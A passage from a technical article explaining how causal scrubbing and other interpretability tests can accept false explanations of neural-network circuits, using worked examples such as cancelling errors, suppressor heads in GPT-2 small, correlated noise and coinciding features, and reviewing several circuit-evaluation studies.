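Take the input (4, 9, 6, +1), whose correct sum is 20. The model outputs 22. If the tester replaces the last element with −1, the output falls to 20, which happens to be correct. For (4, 9, 6, −1), the correct sum is 18 and the model outputs 20. Replacing −1 with +1 raises the output to 22, so the error grows to 4. The four possible combinations are equally likely:

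| Last element of the reference | Last element drawn | Model's error | Scrubbed error | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The scrubbed errors average 2, the same as the model's. Random labels have an error of 6, so the loss recovered is (2 − 6) / (2 − 6), or 100%, although the last element affects every output.

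### Comparing before averaging

In both examples the error is visible on individual inputs and disappears only in the average. A commenter on the post by Scheurer and colleagues therefore contrasted two ways to score a hypothesis:

Difference of the averages = |E[loss] − E[scrubbed loss]|

Average of the differences = E[|loss − scrubbed loss|]

Here E is the average over inputs and random draws. Causal scrubbing normally uses the difference of the averages, which is 0 in both examples. The average of the differences is 0.5 in the XOR example, because half the draws change the output and each change moves the error by 1. In the offset example it is (0 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1. A tester who saw either figure would notice a problem.

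However, the tester has to take the difference for each draw before averaging over an input's draws. Suppose the last element in the offset example could also be 0. For a reference input ending in 0, drawing −1, 0 or +1 gives scrubbed errors of 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 2, the same as the original error, so the input seems unaffected, although two of the three draws changed the output.

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual samples, and Redwood researchers told them they had started to do so. Aggregate scores are still convenient for a researcher who revises a hypothesis many times and wants one number for comparing versions.

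### Why a high loss leaves more room

For errors to cancel, the swaps must improve the model's performance somewhere, and a model that is already right has nothing to improve. The offset example shows how this works if the offset varies:

| Offset added by the model | Model's average error | Average scrubbed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without an offset, half the swaps change the sum by 2, which makes a correct answer wrong each time. The scrubbed error therefore rises to 1, and the hypothesis fails to recover the full loss. With an offset of 2, a swap that lowers the output by 2 removes the model's error entirely, which cancels the error added by the opposite swap.

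If the loss is never negative, the swaps can reduce the average by at most the model's own average loss, L. When improvements and harms cancel exactly, they are equally large, so the average size of the differences can be at most 2L. For a perfect model, L is 0, so nothing can cancel and the two scores are identical. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advise caution with models that generalise poorly. But even a good language model has some loss, because nobody can predict every next word of a text, so errors can still cancel in practice.

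Whether errors cancel also depends on the loss function. If the tester squares the errors in the offset example, the model's loss is 4 and the scrubbed losses are 0, 4, 4 and 16. These average 6, so the false hypothesis no longer recovers all of the loss. Squaring would not help in the XOR example, because every error there is 0 or 1.

### Comparing outputs with outputs

Even a comparison of losses on each input can miss a change, because different outputs can have the same loss. An answer 2 above the label and an answer 2 below it are equally wrong. Several commenters wanted testers to compare the scrubbed output directly with the model's own output. For models that output probabilities, one suggested the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

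D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(k) log(P(k) / Q(k))

P(k) is the intact model's probability for answer k, and Q(k) is the probability after the swaps. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the intact model gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the scrubbed model gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37.

Scheurer and colleagues thought this would be better than most metrics, but that errors might still cancel, because they blamed averaging more than the choice of metric. The commenter replied that cancellation depends on when the averaging happens, which seems right. If the tester compares the outputs on each input before averaging, every divergence is 0 or more, so a difference on one input cannot offset a difference on another.

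A commenter on the appendix to causal scrubbing gave an example in which a network has learned to output sin(x), and the tester measures its squared error on a subset of the data where the label is always 0. Over a full cycle, the average squared error is 1/2. If a hypothesis permits swaps that turn the output into cos(x), the average is still 1/2. The hypothesis therefore recovers 100% of the loss, even though the output at x = 0 has changed from 0 to 1.

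A co-author of causal scrubbing replied that the tester had chosen the wrong measure of behaviour. To explain why the network fits a sine curve, the tester should measure its distance from sin(x). A tester who measures the distance from 0 is instead explaining why the network does as badly as it does, and a cosine does equally badly. The commenter objected that a tester studying an opaque network doesn't know that it computes a sine, but can always compare its outputs before and after the swaps.

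### Whether an explanation must account for noise

Redwood Research preferred average loss so that researchers would not have to explain noise, such as the exact outputs of a network with random, untrained weights. The appendix applies this view to a neuron that stores two features at once, so that one feature disturbs the reading of the other. A researcher might claim that the model reads the first feature and that the disturbance is noise. Causal scrubbing then replaces the disturbance on each input with the disturbance from another input. The errors now fall on different inputs, but their average effect is about the same. Redwood's team considers this a legitimate pass because the model does read the first feature and tolerate the noise.

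A per-input score would penalise this hypothesis. Suppose the disturbance causes an error of 2 on half the inputs and none on the rest. The average error is 1 before and after scrubbing, but the average size of the change in error per input is 1, the same as for the false hypothesis about the last element. The per-input score therefore does not distinguish a hypothesis that sets aside noise from one that overlooks part of the calculation.

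Critics argue that researchers shouldn't be free to call something noise because it averages out. One imagined a hypothesis that a model uses only the sign of an activation and not its size. Doubling the activation should then change nothing. If doubling it changes the outputs but leaves the average loss the same, the hypothesis is still false, because the size affects the calculation.

The disagreement matters most when the model is run on new data. A defender of average loss said that he might want to understand why a model performs well on one dataset to predict whether it will perform well on another, and that random interference would not help with this. The critic had the same goal but drew the opposite conclusion, because a rule that makes little difference on the first dataset may be crucial on the second, and a leftover memorised pattern that was harmless on the first may ruin performance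 on the second. In the offset example, a last element of +1 or −1 has no net effect on the scrubbed loss, but if a new input ended in 100, anyone who relied on the hypothesis would misjudge the output by about 100.

Average loss seems adequate for testing a claim about why the average is what it is. The critics have the stronger case when the claim is about how the model calculates its answers, but a researcher can answer them by stating which part of the output the hypothesis doesn't explain.

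Matching the outputs is not sufficient either. The author who had defended average loss in the sine discussion gave the example of a model that computes

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

with a separate component for each term. A hypothesis that mentions only the first component predicts the right output for every x, but it misses one component that does the same job and another that works against it. He accepted that comparing outputs would let fewer false hypotheses through, and suggested that an explanation which does well on one metric and badly on all others has probably been fitted to that metric.

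Causal scrubbing detects the two missing components only if the tester draws their replacements separately. Redwood's default is to use a single draw, x′, for both. The scrubbed output is then sin(x) + sin(x′) − sin(x′) = sin(x), so the hypothesis passes. With separate draws, x′ and x″, the last two terms no longer cancel, which adds an average squared error of 1.

### Worst cases in published circuits

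KL divergences can't cancel, but a low average can still include a few large ones. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for these by testing three published circuits on individual inputs. The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) completes sentences such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", where the answer is "Tiffany". The greater-than circuit completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. Both are in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the name of the next parameter in the description of a Python function.

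For each task, they sampled 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 replacement inputs and combined them into a million pairs. They resampled every connection outside the circuit from the replacement input, then measured the KL divergence between the intact model's output and the circuit's. In a second version, they paired inputs as the original datasets do, so that the two inputs differed less. For example, an IOI replacement kept the ordinary input's place and object and changed only the names.

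| Circuit | Mean, any pairing | Maximum, any pairing | Mean, original pairing | Maximum, original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The original pairing gives the clearest evidence that averages hide failures. Half the IOI pairs had a divergence of 0.42 or less and 99% had 2.49 or less, but the worst had 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The failures occurred on ordinary sentences. In one, Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The model answered "Stephen", while the circuit confidently answered "Jacob".

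With free pairing, the IOI and docstring circuits do badly on average too. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this harsher test by arguing that the published explanation of the IOI circuit gives no role to the place or the object, so changing them should be harmless. The argument is sound, but the largest divergences may be unreliable. In one of the ten worst IOI pairs, with a listed divergence of 13.35, the model and the circuit both rank "Erica" first. A divergence that large would normally require the circuit to give the model's top answer almost no probability, which is hard to reconcile with the scores listed for the circuit's top answers.

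Some failures follow a pattern. In seven of the ten worst docstring pairs, the replacement input was the same function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the function it was meant to describe had no such parameter. Components outside the circuit evidently influence the answer. For IOI, the paper suggests that some components become active only when romantic objects appear. Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball, and all four kisses come from the same sentence. Across all pairs, results are also especially poor for kisses and necklaces, along with some other objects. The dataset has only eight objects, so the paper's explanation remains a guess.

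The greater-than circuit did much better. Its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst pairs under free pairing. The circuit and the model diverged most when the ordinary year ended in a high number, which permits few answers, and the replacement year ended in a low one, which permits many.

A random sample can put an upper bound on how often bad cases occur, but it can't rule them out. With 1,282 independent samples, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile, but this doesn't limit how bad the worst 5% of cases can be. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring a circuit to stay within a fixed distance of the model on every input in a continuous region around the chosen examples.

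Large errors on single inputs can also come from how the score is calculated. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) examine a common score that divides the circuit's response to a change of input by the model's response. Suppose the model's response is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.72. The ratio is 0.9, close to the ideal value of 1. If the model's response is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.10, the gap is again 0.08, but the ratio is 5. Wu and colleagues conclude that most extreme scores are harmless and result from a small denominator. Their criticism does not apply directly to KL divergence, which involves no such ratio. They also found that different wordings of the same task activate different circuits, sometimes with almost no overlap, so a circuit averaged over many wordings may not describe what the model does with any one of them.

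### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

An average can also hide a failure on a small group of inputs that have something in common. GPT-2 small rarely makes mistakes on the IOI task, choosing the wrong name on only 225 of 26,000 prompts in one test set. A circuit could fail to reproduce all of these mistakes and still agree with the model on more than 99% of prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

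They tested a circuit that researchers had identified by hand and three that algorithms had found by minimising the KL divergence from the model's output. Under mean ablation, the four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its mistakes. Under resampling, they agreed on 91.2% to 97.8% of the correct answers and 17.6% to 51.4% of the mistakes. Guessing at random between the two possible names would reproduce half the mistakes. Most of the circuits did worse than that because they tended to give the correct answer where the model got it wrong. Minimising the average divergence had not ensured that a circuit would match the model in these rare cases.

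This bears on the dispute about noise, because the mistakes might be answers the model chose by a narrow margin, which any small disturbance can change. For some tasks, that explains much of the gap. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, one circuit in the language model Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its mistakes. Among correct answers with margins as narrow as those of the mistakes, it reproduced only 46.7%. But on IOI, the circuits still missed a larger share of the mistakes than of the correct answers with similarly narrow margins.

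Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads that the hand-identified IOI circuit had left out. Restoring a selection of them at particular positions in the sentence raised the circuit's agreement with the model's mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding random heads or biasing the output did not work as well. Many of the mistakes therefore come from computations that the circuit omits, rather than from noise. However, reproducing a high proportion of mistakes does not prove that a circuit is good. In a separate experiment with a circuit found by an algorithm, the team raised the proportion by taking replacement activations from prompts the model had got wrong, but shifting the output towards the wrong name reproduced at least as many mistakes.

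## False explanations that make the model look better

Causal scrubbing relies on the assumption that breaking a real dependence can only hurt the model's performance. But some dependences make the model perform worse on the data in the test, so breaking them improves performance. This improvement can hide the damage from breaking another dependence that the explanation omits.

Redwood Research described this problem when it introduced the method. Its team gave three counterexamples to the claim that ignoring a correlation can only harm the model. That claim would have to be true for the method to work like a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. The team suspects that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation of a network.

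### Components that suppress the right answer

A model may use a rule of thumb that is usually right, along with a component that weakens the rule's effect. Suppose the rule picks the right one of two words 90% of the time. The model gives each word a score, called a logit, and the gap between the two logits determines the words' relative probabilities. A gap of 2.2 gives probabilities of about 90% and 10%, while a gap of 5 gives 99.3% and 0.7%.

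Let components A and B apply the rule, adding 2.2 and 2.8 to the gap. Component S suppresses the rule and subtracts 2.8. The model is then 90% confident in a rule that is right 90% of the time. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right word:

| Active components | Gap | Loss when the rule is right | Loss when the rule is wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
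| A, B and S | 2.2 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| A and B | 5.0 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 0.51 |

S is useful overall because it reduces the loss when the rule is wrong. But a researcher who wants to know how the model applies the rule may choose only examples where the rule is right. On those examples S raises the loss, so scrubbing it lowers the loss from 0.11 to 0.01.

A hypothesis that mentions only A can recover 100% of the loss if the replacement activations for B and S come from sentences about other words. Those activations don't affect the gap between these two words, so it is still 2.2. Yet the hypothesis omits B, which contributes more than A to the answer. More varied data would not expose this error, because B and S cancel on every input, although it would expose a hypothesis that omits only S by raising the average loss from 0.33 to 0.51.

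GPT-2 small contains real suppressors. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found them while studying the IOI task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In this task, the model must choose between two names. For each attention head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names. Replacing any of three "name mover" heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output, sharply reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names.

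Replacing either of two other heads increased the gap. These heads, called negative name movers, also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. On this task they mostly lower the correct name's logit, since the model rarely gives the wrong name the higher logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads keep the model from being too confident, which avoids a very high loss when it makes a mistake.

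*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes both negative heads in GPT-2 small as suppressing words that the model already predicts. It found similar heads in the larger GPT-2 Medium, and weaker examples in Pythia, another family of language models. It also found that if the earlier head in GPT-2 small stops suppressing a name, the later one suppresses it more, because the model still predicts that name strongly when the later head acts. A tester who resamples only the earlier head may therefore see a smaller gain than its direct contribution would suggest.

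Leaving out suppressors may also help a circuit match the model's average. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads, whose average logit gap differed from the model's gap of 3.56 by 0.46. They compared it with a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the two suppressors (the negative heads) or the backup heads that take over when name movers fail. The simpler circuit's gap differed from the model's by only 0.1, although further ablations more easily showed that it was incomplete. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation here, and the simpler circuit lacks several kinds of heads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the suppressors.

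### Noise that shrinks when its parts come from different inputs

The second counterexample involves correlated noise. Suppose a model's output contains two noise terms, A and B, each with variance s², and the correlation between them is r. The variance of their sum is:

Var(A + B) = s² + s² + 2rs² = 2s²(1 + r)

If the tester draws A and B from separate inputs, the correlation disappears and the variance of their sum is 2s². When the noise averages zero and is unrelated to the model's other errors, its variance adds directly to the mean squared error. Separate draws therefore reduce the error by 2rs² if r is positive. If the two terms are identical, r is 1 and the noise contributes half as much error as it would if both came from the same input.

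A negative correlation has the opposite effect. If B compensates for A, drawing them separately removes the compensation and raises the error, so a hypothesis that omits the compensation scores worse on the test. The false improvement occurs only when the terms reinforce each other.

This matters when a neuron stores several features, as in Redwood Research's two-feature example. In a simple version, the correct output is x₁² + x₂², but the neuron holds the sum of the features and the model squares it:

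(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂

The last term is interference between the features. Suppose each feature is independently 0 with probability 1/2, +1 with probability 1/4, and −1 with probability 1/4. The interference is then +2 or −2 on a quarter of inputs and 0 on the rest, so the model's mean squared error is 1, compared with 2 when the labels are shuffled.

If the researcher treats the interference term, 2x₁x₂, as noise and draws the whole term from another input, the average error stays at 1. But causal scrubbing lets the researcher rewrite the term as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂, because this doesn't change the output. If each half comes from a different input, the interference contributes an error of 0.5.

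The researcher can use this improvement to hide a false claim. Suppose the hypothesis says that x₂ doesn't matter, so x₂² also comes from another input. It differs from the correct value by 1 on half of all draws, which adds an error of 0.5:

| Features that supposedly matter | Source of the interference | Scrubbed error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | One input | 1 | 100% |
| x₁ and x₂ | A separate input for each half | 0.5 | 150% |
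| x₁ only | One input | 1.5 | 50% |
| x₁ only | A separate input for each half | 1 | 100% |

In the last row, the hypothesis ignores one of the model's two features and still recovers all of the loss. The researcher could go further and split the interference into ten equal parts, leaving only a tenth of its error. Redwood by default uses one draw for all unimportant inputs to a node, which would keep the parts together. But researchers can rewrite the graph to give the parts separate draws, so the default offers only limited protection.

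Redwood Research gives its own work on the parenthesis classifier as a real example. The head that checks the nesting depth receives a signal from each position in the string. The team first hypothesised that each signal indicates only whether the depth is acceptable at that position. Causal scrubbing therefore replaced each signal with one from a different input that gave the same answer at that position. This hypothesis recovered 77% of the loss.

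The team then made the claim more specific by naming three earlier components that supply the signal. The tester could now draw each component's contribution from a different input, and the rest of the signal from a fourth. More specific hypotheses normally recover less, but this one recovered 84%. The loss fell from 0.97 to 0.69, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.05, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A version with two draws per position fell in between, at 81%.

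The original hypothesis was slightly wrong about the signals. Some inputs with an acceptable depth at a position still carry evidence there that the string is unbalanced, and strong evidence at a single position can make the model answer "unbalanced". This evidence stays intact when the complete signal comes from one such input, but mixing contributions from four inputs dilutes it, so the head wrongly indicates "unbalanced" less often. The Redwood team did not consider the higher score legitimate, because a hypothesis that allows separate draws also implies that drawing the parts together should be harmless, and doing so would give 77% again.

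### Right answers that enter through the choice of replacement

In the third counterexample, a model plays a guessing game. Each input contains a number and a mode, which is equally likely to be EASY or HARD. The model is asked for the last bit of the number's hash, which scrambles the number so thoroughly that the result looks random. It can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know". In EASY mode, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In HARD mode, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" always scores 0.

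The model cannot compute hashes, so its guesses are right half the time. Guessing earns an average of (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5 in EASY mode but (10 − 20) / 2 = −5 in HARD mode. The best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and say "I don't know" in HARD mode, which earns a mean reward of (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25.

Under the false hypothesis, the model behaves as it really does in EASY mode but gives the right answer in HARD mode. Both graphs have only an input and an output, so causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one for which the interpretation I gives the same output. Suppose the reference input is the number 17 in HARD mode, and the last bit of its hash is 1. The interpretation outputs 1, so the replacement can be any HARD input whose correct answer is 1 or any EASY input for which the model guesses 1.

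If the tester draws a HARD input, the model outputs "I don't know". If the tester draws an EASY input, such as the number 52, the model outputs 1. That may be wrong for 52, but the tester compares it with the correct answer for 17, which is 1, so the scrubbed model earns 10 points.

For an EASY reference input, the tester again draws each mode half the time. A replacement in EASY mode gives the same guess as before, which is right half the time. A replacement in HARD mode gives "I don't know". The four cases are equally common:

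| Mode of the reference | Mode of the replacement | Scrubbed output | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | EASY | The model's original guess | 0.5 |
| EASY | HARD | "I don't know" | 0 |
| HARD | EASY | The right answer for the reference | 10 |
| HARD | HARD | "I don't know" | 0 |

The mean is (0.5 + 0 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 2.625, more than ten times the model's actual reward. The scrubbed model also never gives a wrong answer in HARD mode, even though no part of it can compute a hash.

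The right answers come from the interpretation. To find a permitted replacement, the tester must evaluate I on the reference input, which in HARD mode means computing the correct bit. The tester then picks an input on which the model outputs that bit. The hash is computed outside the model, but the result counts toward the model's score.

The large rewards in HARD mode increase the improvement, but scrubbing would improve performance even if both modes had the same rewards. The original model answers correctly on 25% of inputs and wrongly on another 25%. After scrubbing, it answers correctly on 37.5% and wrongly on 12.5%.

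An interchange intervention would reveal this error, because on every HARD input the model outputs "I don't know" while the interpretation outputs 0 or 1. The game is artificial, but the same risk could arise whenever a researcher describes a node by the correct answer to a question that the model cannot reliably answer.

### Scores above 100%

Resampling under a true hypothesis should not change the average, so a score above 100% is evidence against the hypothesis if the excess is too large to be sampling error. In the guessing game, the true hypothesis is that the model guesses in EASY mode and answers "I don't know" in HARD mode. This hypothesis permits only swaps within each mode, which leave the reward at 0.25. A researcher who preferred the hypothesis with the highest reward would choose the false one, so testers should look for the score closest to 100%.

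The percentage of loss recovered can also depend on how the tester shuffles the labels. In the guessing game, shuffling only the correct answers leaves the mean reward at 0.25, because the model was guessing. The formula then divides by zero. If the tester shuffles the modes along with the answers, the HARD rules apply to some guesses and the mean reward falls to −1.125. The false hypothesis then recovers (2.625 + 1.125) / (0.25 + 1.125), or about 273%. The raw averages are easier to interpret here.

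A score above 100% is a useful warning, but a score at or below 100% provides little reassurance. Suppose the model also plays a second game, in which a separate module earns an average of 2.375 points per round. The hypothesis leaves this module out, so scrubbing reduces its earnings to 0. The intact model earns 0.25 + 2.375 = 2.625 points per round, and the scrubbed model earns 2.625 + 0 = 2.625. The totals match even though the hypothesis is wrong about the first game and omits the second. Redwood Research has proposed letting an adversary add omitted details to a hypothesis to expose errors that cancel out in this way.

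Comparing outputs on each input would expose the false hypothesis about the guessing game, because the scrubbed model often outputs an answer where the original outputs "I don't know". But it would not expose the omission of B and S in the first example, because the gap stays the same on every input.

When a model is very good, a hypothesis can barely score above 100%, so the warning almost disappears. If the loss can't be negative, the highest possible score is the shuffled-label loss divided by the difference between that loss and the model's own. For the parenthesis classifier, the shuffled-label loss is 4.30 and the model's loss is 0.0003, so no hypothesis can score above about 100.01%. Separate draws still raised the score from 77% to 84%, because they undid some of the damage from other swaps.

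## Differences the test data cannot reveal

A tester who compares outputs on every input in the dataset can still accept a false hypothesis if none of those inputs exposes the error. Causal scrubbing can only swap activations between inputs in the dataset, and the hypothesis limits which swaps are allowed.

### Features that divide the data in the same way

Causal scrubbing uses a feature in an interpretation, such as "the text is a question", only to divide the dataset into groups within which it may swap activations. Two features that are perfectly correlated on the dataset divide it into the same groups, so the method can't distinguish them, as Redwood Research acknowledges.

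Suppose a model sorts texts into questions and statements. One of its components, Q, has the value 1 if the text ends in a question mark and 0 if it doesn't, and the model outputs "question" whenever Q is 1. A researcher hypothesises that Q detects whether the text is a question. The dataset contains four texts:

| Text | Is a question | Ends in a question mark | Value of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the station? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
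| Did Anna call? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The station is closed. | No | No | 0 |
| Anna called. | No | No | 0 |

The wrong hypothesis permits swaps between the first two texts and between the last two. None of these swaps changes the value of Q, so the hypothesis passes. The correct hypothesis, that Q detects question marks, permits the same swaps and gets the same score. Interchange interventions can't distinguish the two hypotheses either, because the two features agree on every base and source input.

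Suppose we add a fifth text, "Where is the station", with no question mark. It is a question, but Q is 0. Under the researcher's hypothesis, the tester can run the model on "Where is the station?" using Q from the fifth text. The output changes from "question" to "statement", so the swap fails. The correct hypothesis doesn't permit this swap because it groups the fifth text with the two statements.

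Even then, errors can cancel in the average loss, as they did in the XOR example. If the labels record whether each text is a question, the intact model is wrong only on the fifth text, an error rate of 20%. After scrubbing, each of the three questions has a one-in-three chance of receiving a 0, so the error rate is still 20%. But the scrubbed outputs differ from the model's own in about 27% of runs.

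### Features that nearly coincide

Features in real data more often overlap than coincide. Suppose half the texts are questions, a share ε of the questions lack a question mark, and the same share of the statements end in one. A swap between two questions changes Q only if exactly one of them is an exception, which has a probability of 2ε(1 − ε). The same is true of two statements. Swaps between texts picked at random would change Q half the time. If the tester counts changed outputs and rescales the result so that random swaps score 0%, the false hypothesis scores:

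1 − 2ε(1 − ε) / (1/2) = (1 − 2ε)²

The mislabelled detector's score is the square of the correlation between the two features. If the features disagree in 10% of texts, the detector scores 64%. If they disagree in 2%, it scores 92%, and few researchers would suspect a wrong label at that level. If they disagree in 0.1%, it scores 99.6%.

Redwood Research calls such hypotheses partially correct, and says that how much the mistake matters depends on how reliable the user needs the explanation to be. The mistake would rarely matter on carefully edited text, but because Q detects punctuation, it would miss every question in unpunctuated transcripts of speech.

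### Swaps with no second input

A hypothesis can also imply that a swap is harmless even though the dataset contains no other input to swap in. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. A large collection of web pages probably contains only one such text. The algorithm draws from a group that always includes the original input, so if no other input matches, it draws the original again and the activation stays the same. The unchanged output still counts in favour of the hypothesis, even though this part of it was not tested.

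It is easy to calculate how often this happens. If the dataset has N equally likely inputs and the feature has k different values, the chance of drawing the same input again is k/N on average. The table applies this to the earlier three-number model, with a dataset that contains each of the 1,000 combinations of three digits once:

| What the node supposedly stores | Groups | Inputs per group | Draws that return the same input |
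|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first number is above 3 | 2 | 400 or 600 | 0.2% |
| The first number | 10 | 100 | 1% |
| The first two numbers | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All three numbers | 1,000 | 1 | 100% |

The last row is the empty interpretation described earlier. A detailed hypothesis about long texts, even one proposed in good faith, can have the same effect because very few texts will match on every detail.

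More specific hypotheses about the parenthesis classifier scored lower because they added nodes, each with its own draw, and the most specific version combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run. Adding detail to an existing node has the opposite effect, because it splits the groups. Redwood Research describes a way to join two hypotheses so that each node stores the values from both, and a swap is allowed only if both hypotheses allow it. Joining "the first number is above 3" with "the second number is even" would split groups of 400 and 600 into two groups of 200 and two of 300.

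A tester can avoid the problem by writing or generating matching inputs instead of searching for them. This is easy for digits, but for the example with six names, the tester would have to write a second text of more than 300 words or word fragments that still resembles an ordinary web page.

### Features on a continuous scale

If a feature can have any value on a scale, almost every group contains a single input. Suppose a model outputs a number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that a certain node stores x. Causal scrubbing will not replace the node's activation for 0.731 with its activation for 0.732, because the values are not equal. But that swap would help test the hypothesis, since the output should change by only 0.001 if the node stores x and could change by much more if it stores something else.

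Redwood Research considers this rule inconsistent with its own practice, since the rule requires exact equality for swaps while Redwood accepts hypotheses that preserve performance only approximately. The simplest way around the rule is to divide the scale into intervals and claim that only the interval matters. With intervals of width w, the mean squared error after scrubbing is w²/6, compared with 1/6 for shuffled labels, so the hypothesis recovers 1 − w² of the loss. Ten intervals recover 99% of the loss, and two recover 75%. In both cases the researcher is right about what the node stores, but part of the remaining loss comes from rounding, and this could hide a small real mistake or be taken for one.

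In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They then restricted each activation in a circuit to two values, depending on which side of a threshold it fell, and measured the loss. This worked for some tasks but not for others. One node had three meaningful values, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. The activations of other nodes grew steadily through the text, so that the model attended more to recent words. A researcher could understand these nodes well and still fail a test that allows each only two values.

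For one head in the parenthesis classifier, Redwood Research instead used a formula that predicts the head's output from the proportion of open parentheses, and resampled only the error term. This method does not need a second input with the same proportion. The team also experimented with a generalised form of causal scrubbing, in which the hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap and so can make swaps between similar values more likely, but had not settled some conceptual questions, such as how to combine two such hypotheses.

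### What paired prompts keep fixed

Researchers can avoid the search for matching inputs by writing prompts in pairs that differ in only one respect. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the two prompts are Python programs that differ only in whether a variable is initially set to an empty set or an empty string. The model must later predict whether ".add" or "+=" follows the variable's name. A tester can copy an activation from one prompt to the other to see whether it carries information about the variable's type.

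Swapping activations between two prompts doesn't change anything the prompts have in common. In this task, the variable's name differs from pair to pair, but both prompts in a pair use the same name. Part of the circuit copies the name to the end of the prompt, so swapping the activations that carry it has no effect. A proposed circuit without this part could score just as well on the test.

Gao and colleagues found that swaps within pairs made good scores much easier to achieve but led to circuits they considered unsatisfying. They instead replaced each activation with its average over the training data, which removes both the name and the type. Similarly, the study of worst cases in published circuits found that the IOI circuit matched GPT-2 small much better when only the names changed.

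Paired prompts are good for finding the components that respond to one particular difference, but they are a poor test of whether a circuit contains everything the model needs, because the score depends on which differences the researcher chose to include.

### Descriptions that fail on unfamiliar data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues measured how far simplified descriptions of trained models go wrong on new kinds of data. They trained small transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Its first attention layer computes the nesting depth at each position, and its second layer uses the depth to find the right bracket.

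The team simplified the second layer in ways that interpretability researchers commonly use. In one version, they kept only the few dimensions along which the layer's queries and keys vary most, based on 1,000 training strings. In another, called one-hot attention, the layer attends only to the position with the highest score. They then ran the model with each simplification in place and compared its predictions with those of the original:

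| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Agreement with four dimensions | Agreement with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns with different bracket types | Perfect | Nearly 100% | Close |
| New bracket patterns | Nearly perfect | Considerably lower | Close |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Lower | Lower |

A researcher who tested the four-dimensional version only on familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions were enough. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplified versions capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the model needs for harder strings. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. The version with one-hot attention, however, was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper strings, so anyone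 who relied on it would have overestimated the model.

Part of the problem may be that Friedman and colleagues chose the dimensions using training strings. If so, a wider sample could help. But one-hot attention doesn't depend on any sample, and it still diverged from the original model on deeper strings. They also point out that a feature can be crucial for generalisation even if it accounts for little of the variation in a model's activations.

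The results for computer code were more mixed. Friedman and colleagues trained larger models to predict the next character in Java functions, and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models' predictions agreed with the original's less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but agreement did not visibly drop on Java functions with deeper nesting. They suggest that brackets in human-written code appear alongside other clues, so the model depends less on counting them. Simplifying a head that seems to be an induction head had the largest effect. On words that had appeared earlier in the function, agreement fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. However, a tester would already have noticed a problem from the 75% agreement on Java.

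The study tested simplified models rather than causal scrubbing hypotheses, so it can't show how often false hypotheses pass a resampling test. It also covered only small models and simplified one component at a time. It does show that a simplified model can agree almost perfectly with the original on one dataset and disagree greatly on another, even when the original performs well on both.

### Claims limited to a dataset

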